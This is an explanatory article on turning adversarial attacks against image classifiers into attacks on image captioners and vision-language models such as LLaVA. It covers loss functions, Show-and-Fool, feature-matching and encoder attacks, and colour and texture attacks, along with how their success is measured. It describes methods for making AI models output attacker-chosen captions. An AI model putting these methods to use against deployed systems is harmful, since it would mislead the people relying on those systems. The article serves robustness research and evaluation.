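# Adapting adversarial attacks on image classifiers to image captioning by replacing the loss

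## Background: attacks on classifiers, caption generators and what changes between them

An adversarial attack alters an input so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output or one the attacker chose. Researchers designed most attacks on images for classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". A captioner instead writes a sentence about the picture. To aim a classifier attack at a captioner, an attacker usually keeps the attack's way of altering pictures and replaces its loss, the number that the attack raises or lowers while it searches for an altered picture. The replacement is easy to write down, but the attack has to be tested to see whether it still works. It can fail in two ways, by leaving the caption more or less intact or by visibly spoiling the picture.

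### How an attack on a classifier works

Take a photograph $x$ with the correct label $y$, and a classifier $f$ that gives every label on its list a probability. The attacker fixes a search space, meaning the set of changes the attack may make, and a loss. For classifiers the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to $y$. At a probability of 0.9 the cross-entropy is 0.11 and at 0.1 it is 2.30, so raising the loss means draining probability from the right answer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, write the search as

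$$x_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)$$

where $\|x'-x\|_p$ measures the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is its upper limit. In their benchmark no colour value in any pixel may move by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

An attacker who can compute gradients (the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value) can use them to raise the loss directly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value once, by the full $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. Its iterative version, I-FGSM, takes a series of smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping any change larger than $\epsilon$. An attacker without gradients can try random changes, query the model after each one, and keep those that raise the loss. With or without gradients, an iterative attack can stop as soon as the label changes, $f(x') \neq y$. The attack success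 rate is the share of altered images that get a wrong label.

Attacks differ in the attacker's goal and in how much the attacker knows about the victim, the model whose output the attacker wants to change. A white-box attacker knows all of the victim's internals, a grey-box attacker knows some of them, and a black-box attacker knows none. A black-box attacker can build the image on a surrogate, a substitute model whose gradients the attacker can compute, and the image may also fool the victim. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only with an output the attacker chose beforehand.

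### Small changes and inconspicuous ones

The limit $\epsilon$ makes this a norm-bounded attack, so the numerical size of the pixel changes stays under a fixed ceiling, usually so low that a person would not notice them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubted that many real attackers face such a ceiling. In one of their examples, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright filter can crop the picture or add a wide border, because the viewers have no original to compare it with and would not mind anyway. The paper therefore distinguishes several rules an attacker might face. An "indistinguishable" change must escape a human who knows the original. A "content-preserving" change may be obvious, as long as the picture still shows the same thing. A "non-suspicious" input may be anything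 that a human would take for a real input.

Later work used the last of these names, "non-suspicious", loosely for attacks that shift colours or lighting by large amounts while the image still looks natural, also called "unrestricted" attacks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Light as Deception*, call such attacks non-suspicious but also require them to keep the visual content of the original, which is the content-preserving rule. This extra requirement matters a lot for captions. If an attack turns a red bus blue, "a blue bus on a street" correctly describes the altered picture but will score badly against captions that people wrote for the original. The problem rarely arises with classifier labels because they seldom mention colour.

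### How a captioner writes a sentence

A captioner has two parts. The image encoder turns the picture into features, a long list of numbers, and the text decoder writes words from them. The parts have changed over the years. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, trace encoders from convolutional networks to vision transformers and decoders from recurrent networks to transformers, but the division of labour has stayed. At each step the decoder takes the features and the words so far, computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, picks one, and goes on until it picks an end symbol. For a caption $S = (S_1, \dots, S_N)$, where $S_1$ is a start symbol, the chain rule of probability gives

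$$\log P(S \mid x) = \sum_{t=2}^{N} \log P(S_t \mid x, S_1, \dots, S_{t-1}).$$

In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used this form for Show-and-Fool, which they describe as the first attack on a neural captioner.

Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* that the decoder receives the output of a hidden layer of the encoder, not a label. Changing the label therefore need not change the decoder's input much. Each word depends on the earlier words as well as on the picture, so after "a cat sleeping on a", the word "sofa" is likely for almost any pixels. Show-and-Tell, an early captioner, gives the decoder the image features once, at the start, while Show-Attend-and-Tell supplies them at every word. Aafaq and colleagues suspected that this difference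 was why their attack, which works through the encoder alone, did slightly better on Show-Attend-and-Tell.

### One objective for both

Both attacks fit a single formula. Let $z$ stand for the settings of an alteration, $Z$ for the search space from which they come, and $T_z(x)$ for the altered picture. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{z \in Z} \; J\big(f(T_z(x)),\, r\big) \quad \text{subject to } T_z(x) \text{ looking natural},$$

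where $f$ is now any model, $r$ is a reference (a label, a caption, another image) and $J$ is the loss. In a norm-bounded attack $T_z(x) = x + z$, and $Z$ holds every pattern of pixel changes smaller than $\epsilon$. In a colour attack $z$ might be the shape of a colour curve, and in a relighting attack the colours of a lamp. For a targeted attack $J$ is the negative of a distance from the chosen output, so that the same maximisation applies.

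Yang and colleagues state the side condition as a requirement that the human visual system respond identically to both pictures. No program can check this, so every attack uses a proxy. One proxy is the norm limit. Chen and colleagues instead minimised $c \cdot \text{loss} + \|\delta\|_2^2$, where $\delta$ is the pixel change, and searched for a value of $c$ that made the attack succeed without much distortion. Many colour attacks rely on the transformation itself, on the theory that a smooth colour adjustment looks like an edit a photographer might have made.

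An adapted attack keeps $T_z$ and $Z$ but replaces $J$ and $r$. It must also drop the stopping rule. Yang and colleagues removed the condition that the label differ and had the attack maximise a loss that also rewards closeness to the clean image. The new loss cannot enlarge the search space. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to adjust, while a simple colour filter may have a few dozen. If no setting of the filter produces an image that the captioner misdescribes, no choice of $J$ will find one.

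### Three losses in place of the label

The nearest relative of the classifier's loss is word-by-word cross-entropy,

$$J = -\sum_{t} \log P(w_t \mid T_z(x), w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $w$ is a correct caption and the attacker wants $J$ high. For a targeted attack $w$ is the chosen caption and the attacker wants the sum low. Chen and colleagues also tried a version on the raw scores behind the probabilities. It asks only that the target word at each position beat its closest rival by a set margin, and positions that have reached the margin drop out of the gradient, so the search concentrates on the rest. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, applied a loss of this kind to vision-language models, which take a picture and a written instruction and answer in text. Their untargeted attack needs no human caption, because its reference is whatever the model wrote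 about the clean image.

Word-by-word cross-entropy requires gradients through the whole captioner, including the decoder. The attacker computes this loss with the reference caption's words in the earlier positions, but at run time the captioner continues from words it has generated itself, so the loss may not reflect the caption that the model produces.

A loss based on the similarity of image features needs only the encoder, which makes a grey-box attack possible. Aafaq and colleagues minimized the squared distance between the hidden-layer features of the altered picture and those of a target picture. The decoder then receives nearly the same features as it would for the target picture, so it tends to produce that picture's caption. Untargeted versions push the features away from those of the clean image. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large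 Vision-Language Models*, started from a target sentence, used a text-to-image generator to create a picture of it, and matched the altered image's features to those of the generated picture.

The remaining replacement compares image features with text features directly. It relies on paired encoders such as CLIP, which were trained on captioned web images to give a picture and its caption similar features. The attacker raises or lowers $f_\phi(x')^\top g_\psi(c)$, the inner product of the picture's features and the sentence's. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on one CLIP model. An unrelated photograph had a similarity of 0.142 to the target sentence, and a picture generated from that sentence had 0.313. Altering the photograph to match the generated picture's features raised its similarity to the sentence to 0.302, while altering it to match the sentence's features raised the similarity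 to 0.570.

A photograph of something else ended up matching the sentence nearly twice as well as a picture of what the sentence describes. I would not read that as a stronger attack on a caption, because past some point the score no longer reflects content.

Zhao and colleagues worried that vision-language models may treat a sentence as a bag of words, ignoring word order. Their final pipeline starts from the generated image, queries the victim model, compares the returned text with the target sentence, and estimates a gradient from the effect of small random changes to the image.

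### A label that flips and a caption that does not

Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier gives a photograph of a sleeping cat the label "tabby cat" with probability 0.46 and "tiger cat" with 0.42. A captioner writes "a cat sleeping on a sofa" for the same photograph. A slight change to the pixels moves the two labels to 0.41 and 0.47. The label has flipped, and the attack on the classifier is over. The same change has this effect on the words of the original caption:

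| | a | cat | sleeping | on | a | sofa | whole caption | log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.121 | −2.11 |
| after | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.090 | −2.41 |

The word-by-word loss has risen by 0.30, compared with 0.12 for the classifier's cross-entropy. If the probability of "lying" in the third position rose from 0.35 to 0.42, overtaking "sleeping", the captioner now writes "a cat lying on a sofa".

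The noun stayed the same because "cat" had a large lead. Its closest rival, "dog", went from 0.04 to 0.05. Measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the leader and its closest rival, the lead shrank by similar amounts, 0.23 for the labels and 0.25 for the nouns. But "tabby cat" started with a lead of only 0.09, while "cat" started with one of 3.09. Part of this gap arises because the label list separates kinds of cat that a caption puts under one word. The figures favor the point being made, and a strong attack would make more than a slight change.

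An attack on a captioner can change the caption but leave it true, so it is unclear whether a change in the text should count as success. Treating each caption as a label does not help because, as Chen and colleagues note, there would be more labels than training images, and many of them would mean the same thing. Luo and colleagues nevertheless adapted the classifier criterion, that the label changed, and counted their untargeted attack as successful whenever the caption differed from the one for the clean image, even if the only change was "lying" for "sleeping".

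### Scores for captions and for pictures

Most studies grade the damage by degrees, with scores that compare the generated caption with human ones. Five are standard:

- BLEU measures how many of the caption's words and short word sequences also occur in the human captions, with a penalty for brevity (BLEU-1 uses single words, BLEU-4 sequences of up to four).
- ROUGE looks from the other side, at how much of the human captions' wording turns up in the generated one.
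- METEOR matches single words, accepts shared stems and synonyms, and gives most weight to covering the human caption.
- CIDEr compares word sequences after giving rare, informative ones more weight than common ones, and can exceed 1.
- SPICE turns captions into graphs of objects, attributes and relations and compares the graphs.

A lower score means a stronger untargeted attack. Targeted attacks are scored against the chosen caption, so a higher score means a stronger attack.

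BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE all ignore the image, and a single wrong noun can lower a score very little. Against the human caption "a cat sleeping on a sofa", the harmless "a cat lying on a sofa" and the false "a dog sleeping on a sofa" both match five words out of six, a BLEU-1 of 0.83. Sarto and colleagues report how well each score distinguishes a correct caption from one with a wrong word on the FOIL test set. Accuracy was 85.7% for CIDEr, 75.5% for SPICE, 70.1% for METEOR, 66.2% for BLEU-4 and 54.6% for ROUGE, which is barely better than chance. When an attack lowers ROUGE but barely changes CIDEr, CIDEr is the better indicator of whether the caption now names the wrong things.

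In practice, the scores also cover a narrower range than 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues ran Show-and-Tell and Show-Attend-and-Tell on the same 1,000 unaltered photographs, and the BLEU-1 between the two sets of captions was only 0.65. Their strongest attack largely replaced the captions, but the new ones still had a BLEU-1 of 0.34 and a METEOR of 0.11 with the originals, because captions share common phrases such as "a man on a" whatever they describe.

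That floor affects how to interpret success rates that use a threshold. Aafaq and colleagues thought requiring an exact match with the target caption was too strict, so they also counted captions above a set METEOR score. At their largest pixel budget, 64.1% of attacks on Show-and-Tell produced the exact caption and 90.1% passed a threshold of 0.15, not far above the score unrelated captions can reach. *Chain of Attack* (2024) proposes another automatic way to compute success. Rates from different studies are therefore seldom comparable.

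NIQE and BRISQUE score a picture's visual quality without the original image, and a lower score on either should mean better quality. NIQE measures how far a picture's statistics are from those of undistorted natural photographs. BRISQUE, from *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain* (Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik, 2012), estimates lost "naturalness" from the statistics of brightness after local normalisation. Neither measures whether the picture still shows the same scene.

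### Three things called transfer

When Yang and colleagues write of transferring attacks from classification to captioning, they mean reusing the attack method. The attacker runs the attack again from scratch, with a new loss, against the captioner itself. This adapted attack can use everything the attacker knows about the captioner.

An attacker can instead reuse an adversarial image made for one task, such as fooling a classifier, by showing it unchanged to a model that does another, such as captioning. The attacker runs no new search and uses no information about the captioner to make the image.

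In most of the literature on classifiers, though, transfer means that an image made to fool a surrogate also fools a victim that does the same task. An attack's success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of how well it transfers. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, images from one-step FGSM fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, 49.2% of the time and another network, VGG-16, 54.6% of the time. I-FGSM raised the rate on ResNet-50 to 99.6% but lowered the rate on VGG-16 to 36.5%. The drop can be steeper between vision-language models. Luo and colleagues found success rates near zero when they moved images between models with significantly different architectures, and about 10% between BLIP-2 and its close relative InstructBLIP. The definition of transfer also has to be looser for captioners, so Chen and colleagues counted an image as transferable if the second captioner wrote a sentence similar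 to the target.

These meanings can overlap in one experiment. If an adversarial image made for a classifier is shown to a captioner with a different encoder, both the model and the task change, and a failure could come from either change. If the captioner's encoder is the same classifier that the attacker fooled, only the task changes.

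## A 2018 experiment: fooling only the classifier inside a captioner

The encoder of Show-and-Tell began as Inception-v3, a network that Google trained to classify photographs, so pictures that fool Inception-v3 might also fool the captioner. Chen and colleagues tested this as a control experiment in their 2018 ACL paper on Show-and-Fool. They used a standard attack to alter pictures so that Inception-v3 would misclassify them, then gave the same pictures to Show-and-Tell. Inception-v3 gave every picture the wrong label they had chosen, but at most 34.5% of the pictures fooled the captioner. Other researchers have since tested large vision-language models with images made to fool classifiers.

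Chen and colleagues' own attack, which used a loss made for captions, fooled the same captioner almost every time, so their results don't establish their conclusion that captioners are inherently harder to attack than classifiers. Later attacks fooled captioners through the encoder alone, which suggests that the classifier attack was less effective mostly because it targeted the class label.

### The control experiment

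Chen and colleagues took 800 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, all of which Inception-v3 classified correctly. They gave each photograph a random wrong label as its target. Both the true label and the target had to share at least one word with Show-and-Tell's vocabulary, so that the captioner could write that word. Then they ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with I-FGSM and with a method by Carlini and Wagner that looks for a small change sufficient to produce the chosen label. They set both to allow fairly large changes, hoping that more of the effect would reach the caption.

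Both attacks succeeded on the classifier 100% of the time. On Show-and-Tell, I-FGSM succeeded 34.5% of the time and Carlini-Wagner 22.4%, even though the criterion was lenient. An attack counted as successful if the caption contained any word from the target label or from its hypernyms, the more general nouns above it in WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its labels. Hypernyms up to five levels above the label counted, so for the target "broccoli", a caption with "vegetable" or "food" was enough.

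The criterion may have been looser than intended. The hypernyms of "broccoli" include "green goods" and "garden truck", an old name for market vegetables. Chen and colleagues list "cruciferous" as a separate word, so they seem to have split phrases into words. If they split all of them, "a truck parked on a street" would count as a caption about broccoli. If the photograph showed one breed of dog and the target was another breed, the word "dog" would also count, though the captioner would probably have written it anyway. Chen and colleagues report no success rate for the unaltered photographs, so these accidental matches can't be subtracted. The real effect of the classifier attacks was below 34.5% and 22.4%, perhaps well below.

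I-FGSM also changed the pictures far more, with a mean $L_2$ distortion (the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes) of 15.596, compared with 2.870 for Carlini-Wagner. That may be why I-FGSM did better on the captioner. Carlini-Wagner penalises the size of its changes, so it tends to make only those needed to fool the classifier and leave the rest of what the encoder computes mostly unchanged.

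### Keeping the search and changing the loss

Show-and-Fool is itself a Carlini-Wagner attack with a different loss. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) minimised the sum of the distortion and $c$ times a loss. They wrote each pixel value as a hyperbolic tangent to keep it within the valid range, and searched for the smallest $c$ at which the attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues kept all of this. They started at $c = 1$, multiplied it by ten until the attack worked, and then narrowed it down, running 1,000 optimisation steps for each value.

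For a chosen caption $S$, one of the two losses is the word-by-word cross-entropy, $-\log P(S \mid x+\delta)$.

The other loss uses the raw scores behind the probabilities. At position $t$ the decoder gives each word $k$ in its vocabulary a score $z_t^{(k)}$, and turns the scores into probabilities by

$$p_t^{(k)} = \frac{e^{z_t^{(k)}}}{\sum_i e^{z_t^{(i)}}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every word at that position, so it cancels when two words are compared: $\log (p_t^{(a)}/p_t^{(b)}) = z_t^{(a)} - z_t^{(b)}$. The target word therefore comes first exactly when its score is above that of its best rival. This gives the margin loss

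$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = \sum_t \max\Big\{-\kappa,\; \max_{k \ne S_t} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(S_t)}\Big\}.$$

The floor $-\kappa$ ends the reward for a word once its lead reaches $\kappa$. Chen and colleagues mostly used $\kappa = 1$, which means that the target word must be about 2.7 times as probable as its closest rival. (Their own derivation drops the denominator as a constant, although it changes with the picture and with the earlier words. The comparison at a single position doesn't need that step.)

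Both losses score each target word as if the decoder had already written the earlier words of the target caption. If the target word scores highest at every position, a decoder that always picks the top word will write the whole target caption, because each word it writes meets the condition assumed for the next. A decoder that keeps several partial captions could still choose a different sentence, so Chen and colleagues checked the caption it actually produced.

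For a one-word caption, the margin loss is the loss Carlini and Wagner had used for labels, with the vocabulary in place of the labels. They had compared seven losses on a classifier of handwritten digits and found a threefold difference in image quality between the best and the worst, which was cross-entropy. On the captioner, the choice of loss hardly mattered. The margin loss produced the exact target caption for 95.8% of photographs at a mean distortion of 2.213, and the log-probability loss did so for 95.4% at 1.858. The extra lead that $\kappa = 1$ requires probably accounts for some of the difference in distortion.

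Show-and-Fool also has a keyword variant, for an attacker who wants certain words in the caption but doesn't care where. For each keyword, it computes the margin at every position and counts only the best one. There is no target sentence to supply the earlier words, so the attack starts from the clean picture's caption and replaces it every five steps with the captioner's current output. Two keywords can compete for the same position, because "a dog" and "a cat" may both be likely openings but only one can be written. The attack therefore gives a keyword a large penalty at any position where another keyword is already the top prediction. The success rates were 97.1%, 97.5% and 96.0% with one, two and three keywords. One photograph of a cake was captioned "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

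### Is a captioner harder to attack?

Chen and colleagues set the classifier attacks beside Show-and-Fool and took the gap as confirmation that captioning is the harder target. The comparison changes several things at once:

| | Classifier attacks | Show-and-Fool |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 800 from ImageNet | 1,000 from MSCOCO |
| Target | a random ImageNet label | Show-and-Tell's own caption for another photograph |
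| Success means | one word of the label or its hypernyms | the exact caption |
| Success on the captioner | 34.5% (I-FGSM), 22.4% (Carlini-Wagner) | 95.8% |
| Mean $L_2$ distortion | 15.596 (I-FGSM), 2.870 (Carlini-Wagner) | 2.213 |

The criterion favours the classifier attacks, but the photographs and targets favour Show-and-Fool. Show-and-Tell was trained on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with human captions, so ImageNet pictures are less like its training data. It can certainly produce a caption that it has already written for another photograph, but an ImageNet label may be a word in its vocabulary that it almost never uses.

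The keyword attack with a single keyword is a closer comparison because it too needs only one word to succeed. It succeeded 97.1% of the time at a mean distortion of 1.589, without counting hypernyms as successes. The photographs and the choice of words still differ, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 percentage points.

The gap is real, but it is between two ways of attacking the same captioner, so it doesn't show whether captioners are harder to attack than classifiers. Testing that would require comparing the smallest distortion that produces a chosen label with the smallest that produces a chosen caption, on the same photographs. Chen and colleagues didn't measure this, and they had deliberately loosened the settings of the classifier attacks. Their measurements do make the captioner look fragile. A distortion of 2.213, spread over the 268,203 colour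 values of an Inception-v3 input, typically changes each value by about half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

They also argued that a targeted attack usually gets harder as the list of labels grows, and that the list of possible captions is nearly infinite, so any one caption should occupy almost none of the search space. But Show-and-Tell uses only a small part of that list. Shallue (2016), in Google's announcement *Show and Tell*, notes that the system often reuses human captions from its training data when a new scene resembles an old one. Chen and colleagues drew their targets from the captions it does write, so the size of the full list matters much less. A success rate of 95.8% is what one would expect if it didn't matter at all.

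The encoder inside the captioner is also not quite the network that classifies ImageNet. Shallue explains that the released captioner's encoder started as Inception-v3 and was then trained further, together with the decoder, on human captions. This fine-tuning made the captioner better at describing colours, for instance. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether they attacked the original or the fine-tuned network in the control experiment. It was most likely the original, because a captioner doesn't need a layer that outputs labels. If so, some of the failures came from the change of network rather than the change of task.

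### Matching features instead of labels

The Show-and-Tell captioner feeds its decoder the output of the classifier's last hidden layer, according to *Show and Tell* (2016). In Inception-v3, this layer outputs 2,048 numbers, which the classifier converts into about 1,000 label scores with a linear map. A linear map from 2,048 dimensions to 1,000 must send at least 1,048 dimensions to zero, so two pictures can have identical label scores and still give the decoder different features. An attack can also push one label to the top while barely changing most of the features.

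An attacker who knows only the encoder can target its features directly. In *Mimic and Fool*, Chaturvedi and Garain (2019) did this to create a picture that looks nothing like a given photograph but gets the same caption. Starting from a blank image, they minimised the squared distance between its features and those of the photograph, without using a caption or any part of the decoder. On 1,000 MSCOCO photographs, Show-and-Tell produced exactly the same caption for both pictures in 74.0% of cases. Show-Attend-and-Tell, which used a different encoder, VGG16, did so in 81.0%.

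These pictures look like noise, which would alert any human viewer. In a second version, One Image Many Outputs, Chaturvedi and Garain started from a fixed photograph of a tray of food and took fewer and smaller steps, so that the result still looked like the tray. The success rates fell to 56.9% on Show-and-Tell and 50.3% on Show-Attend-and-Tell, but many of the failed captions were close to the intended ones. On Show-and-Tell, their mean METEOR score against the intended captions was 0.322, about three times the score Chen and colleagues had found between captions with little in common.

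Chaturvedi and Garain also ran Show-and-Fool from the same photograph of the tray, which gives the best available measure of how much access to the decoder helps. Show-and-Fool succeeded 95.1% of the time, against 56.9% for the feature attack, and added far less noise. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for smaller changes, was 52.5, against 23.8 for the feature attack. These ratios correspond to typical changes of about 0.6 and 16 steps out of 255. Chaturvedi and Garain point out that Show-and-Fool can also exploit weaknesses of the decoder and can stop as soon as the right caption appears. The feature attack runs for a fixed number of steps because it doesn't check the caption. Its task is also harder than it needs to be, because it tries to reproduce all the features of one particular photograph when many other sets of features would give the same sentence.

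Aafaq and colleagues took up the idea two years later and described their attack as the first on a captioner through the encoder alone, although Chaturvedi and Garain had already published one. Aafaq and colleagues trained a second network, a generator, to turn a fixed random pattern into pixel changes of limited size. They trained it so that adding these changes to a source photograph brings the photograph's features closer to those of the target photograph. The target is a picture, so the attacker doesn't need to know what caption the captioner would produce for it.

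On Show-and-Tell, the share of captions that exactly matched the target rose from 31.9% at the smallest limit on pixel changes to 64.1% at the largest. On Show-Attend-and-Tell, it rose from 39.3% to 66.7%. In a table comparing their method with Chen and colleagues' control experiment, Aafaq and colleagues give their own Show-and-Tell result as 66.7%, which is the Show-Attend-and-Tell figure. Using the correct figure, 64.1%, makes little difference to the comparison.

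They also measured the damage to two simple captioners of their own, which differed in decoder size. With the smaller decoder, the lightest attack cut CIDEr from 77.0 to 23.6 and the heaviest cut it to 10.1, while BLEU-1 only fell from 65.3 to 42.9. The captions had lost their informative words but kept the common ones. Scores fell in nearly the same way with the larger decoder, so the extra size offered no real protection against bad features.

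### The label or the missing decoder

The control experiment was at a disadvantage compared with Show-and-Fool because it targeted a label and didn't use the decoder. The feature attacks also don't use the decoder, but they don't target a label. If not using the decoder had been the main problem, the feature attacks should have done about as badly as the classifier attacks.

They did much better, even with small changes. Aafaq and colleagues' results are the most useful comparison, because Chaturvedi and Garain's pictures were much noisier. At Aafaq and colleagues' smallest limit, successful pictures had a mean distortion of 1.76, compared with 2.870 for Carlini-Wagner, and 31.9% of attempts gave the exact caption. Carlini-Wagner got a single acceptable word in only 22.4% of attempts. At their largest limit, the distortion was 6.56, less than half of I-FGSM's, and 64.1% of attempts gave the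 exact caption, while I-FGSM succeeded in 34.5% even under the lenient criterion. Targeting a label was probably the larger handicap in the 2018 experiment.

This comparison is across papers with different setups. Aafaq and colleagues attacked all the photographs of one class with a single target picture, which may be easier than using a new random target each time. Chaturvedi and Garain used the encoder's fine-tuned weights. They mention that success drops with the original weights but don't say by how much. None of these studies ran a label attack, a feature attack and a caption attack on the same photographs with the same targets.

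A later experiment on vision-language models comes closer, though it is untargeted. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder is a CLIP model. CLIP divides a picture into patches and outputs a feature vector for each, plus one summary vector used for classification. LLaVA's language model uses only the patch vectors. The attack altered photographs to make CLIP's output as dissimilar as possible from its output on the clean version, changing no colour value by more than 4 steps out of 255. Targeting the summary vector lowered CIDEr from 115.5 to 25.5, while targeting the patch vectors lowered it to 7.1. The encoder, the limit and the kind of access were the same, so the difference comes from which output the loss measured. Targeting both together gave 10.5, a weaker attack than targeting the patch vectors alone.

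They also derived an upper bound on how much a change in the summary vector carries over to the patch vectors. With CLIP's 256 patches, the bound is about 3/16 of the size of the original change. The proof covers only a single layer and assumes that the layer weights all patches almost equally, so the caption scores are better evidence than the bound.

Access to the language model helped surprisingly little. One attack that used a caption loss and gradients through all of LLaVA lowered CIDEr to 13.1, a weaker result than that of the attack on the patches. Another, which used more computation, reached 3.1. Disrupting the features in almost any direction is enough to ruin a caption, but Show-and-Fool had to produce one exact sentence, which is probably why its advantage over the feature attack on the tray of food was much larger.

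The direction in which the attack moves the features still matters, however. When Mei and colleagues kept the patch vectors but measured dissimilarity by Euclidean distance instead of the angle between vectors, CIDEr fell only to 39.6, a smaller drop than attacking the summary vector had produced. They suspect that Euclidean distance lets the attack concentrate its changes in a few dimensions that the next layer hardly uses. Chaturvedi and Garain, and Aafaq and colleagues, had used Euclidean distance with good results, but they were pulling features towards a target. An attack that only pushes features away from the clean ones can move them in many directions, some of which leave the caption nearly intact.

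## Colour and texture attacks aimed at a single word of a caption

Most of the attacks on captioners so far kept the change to each pixel small. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) made visible changes that they tried to keep natural. They designed two attacks for classifiers and then applied both to a captioner. cAdv recolours a photograph, and tAdv gives it the texture of another picture. They measured how often the attacks worked on classifiers and asked people how the pictures looked, but they only show examples for the captioner.

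### Recolouring a photograph with cAdv

cAdv works through a neural network that colours black-and-white photographs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors*, trained this network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, as a tool for people who want to colour old pictures. Its inputs are the lightness of the photograph, a set of colour hints (this spot should be red) and a mask marking where the hints are. Without the mask, the network couldn't distinguish a spot that has no hint from a spot that ought to be grey. The network then fills in colours for the whole picture.

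The attacker leaves the network and the lightness alone and adjusts the hints and the mask. Write $C$ for the colourisation network, $F$ for the classifier, $L$ for the lightness, $h$ for the hints, $m$ for the mask and $t$ for the target label. The attack then solves

$$\min_{h,\,m} \; J\big(F(C(L, h, m)),\, t\big),$$

where $J$ is the cross-entropy of the target label. Gradients run back through the classifier and the colourisation network to the hints. The colours can move as far as the network will let them, but most edges and shading stay put because they are in the lightness.

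cAdv adjusts three numbers per pixel, two for the hints and one for the mask, which is as many as an attack on the pixels themselves. The colourisation network probably smooths away a lot of what the attacker puts in, but cAdv still has a far larger search space than a simple colour filter.

A shirt can be almost any colour without looking odd, but skin can't. Bhattad and colleagues use the colourisation network to identify regions where the choice of colour is limited in this way. For every pixel, the network also outputs a probability for each of 313 colours. If the probability is concentrated on a few colours, its entropy (a measure of spread) is low and the colour is unambiguous. The attack divides the photograph into eight clusters by colour, averages the entropy within each, and takes hints from the original photograph in the clusters where entropy is lowest. Those regions start with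 their true colours, and the attack has more freedom to change colours elsewhere. It uses 50 hints by default. The subscript in a variant's name is the number of clusters that supply hints, so cAdv₈ takes them from all eight.

### Borrowing a texture with tAdv

tAdv relies on an idea from style transfer, that a texture consists of small patterns which tend to occur together. A network such as VGG19, a classifier, computes many feature maps, each of which records where in the picture some pattern occurs. Multiplying two maps point by point and adding up the products gives a large total if the two patterns share the same places. A table of these totals for all pairs of maps is a Gram matrix. It keeps no record of where anything was, so it describes the texture of a picture without its layout. Bhattad and colleagues pair maps from different layers of VGG19:

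$$G^{l,m}_{ij}(x) = \sum_p F^{l}_{i,p}(x)\, F^{m}_{j,p}(x),$$

where $F^{l}_{i,p}$ is the value of map $i$ in layer $l$ at point $p$, after enlarging the coarser map to match the finer one. These cross-layer matrices also capture how fine patterns go with coarse ones.

As its texture source $s$, the attack takes the picture from the target class that is nearest to the photograph. It then minimises

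$$\alpha \, D\big(G(x'), G(s)\big) + \beta \, J\big(F(x'), t\big),$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two sets of matrices and $\beta$ is small. Fur or scales from the target class already push the classifier towards the target label, and the small cross-entropy term does the rest.

With full knowledge of the classifier, both attacks produced the chosen label about 98 to 100% of the time.

### How natural the pictures looked

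Bhattad and colleagues also showed people an altered picture alongside its original and asked which one was realistic. The preference score is the share of times people picked the altered picture, so 0.5 means they couldn't tell the two apart. The headline scores, 0.476 for cAdv and 0.433 for tAdv, are for the best variant of each attack. The best cAdv variant was cAdv₈, which takes hints from every part of the photograph. The worst variants of cAdv and tAdv scored 0.427 and 0.406. Assuming people either spotted the altered picture or guessed, they spotted it about 5% of the time at a score of 0.476 and about 19% of the time at 0.406.

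A later and stricter test, in *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), gave a very different result. Its 61 participants each rated 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 50 cAdv pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The unaltered photographs averaged 0.919 and the cAdv pictures −1.674, a gap of 2.59, when the margin set for accepting the two groups as equivalent was 0.2. Fazlija and colleagues also criticise the earlier human studies, including that of Bhattad and colleagues, for offering no statistically significant insights. To show that people can't tell the difference, a study has to fix a margin and show that the difference falls inside it, so a score close to 0.5 isn't enough.

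The format of the question doesn't explain the disagreement, because only the raters in the first study saw the original alongside, which should have made alterations easier to spot. The raters in the second study had passed a colour-vision test and practised on recoloured pictures, which must have helped them, but the pictures themselves probably mattered more. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that had been trained on adversarial images to make it harder to fool. cAdv fooled it on only 30.8% of photographs, even though any wrong label counted as a success. They suggest that fooling such a network requires more obtrusive changes, and that the sample images in the earlier papers may have been chosen strategically.

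The researchers showed the altered pictures to four ordinary networks to check whether the choice of network was driving their findings. The number of networks a picture fooled was almost unrelated to how real it looked. But this tested transfer, using pictures built against the robust network, so it doesn't show how cAdv pictures look when the victim network is easy to fool. I guess they look better than −1.674 suggests and worse than 0.476 suggests.

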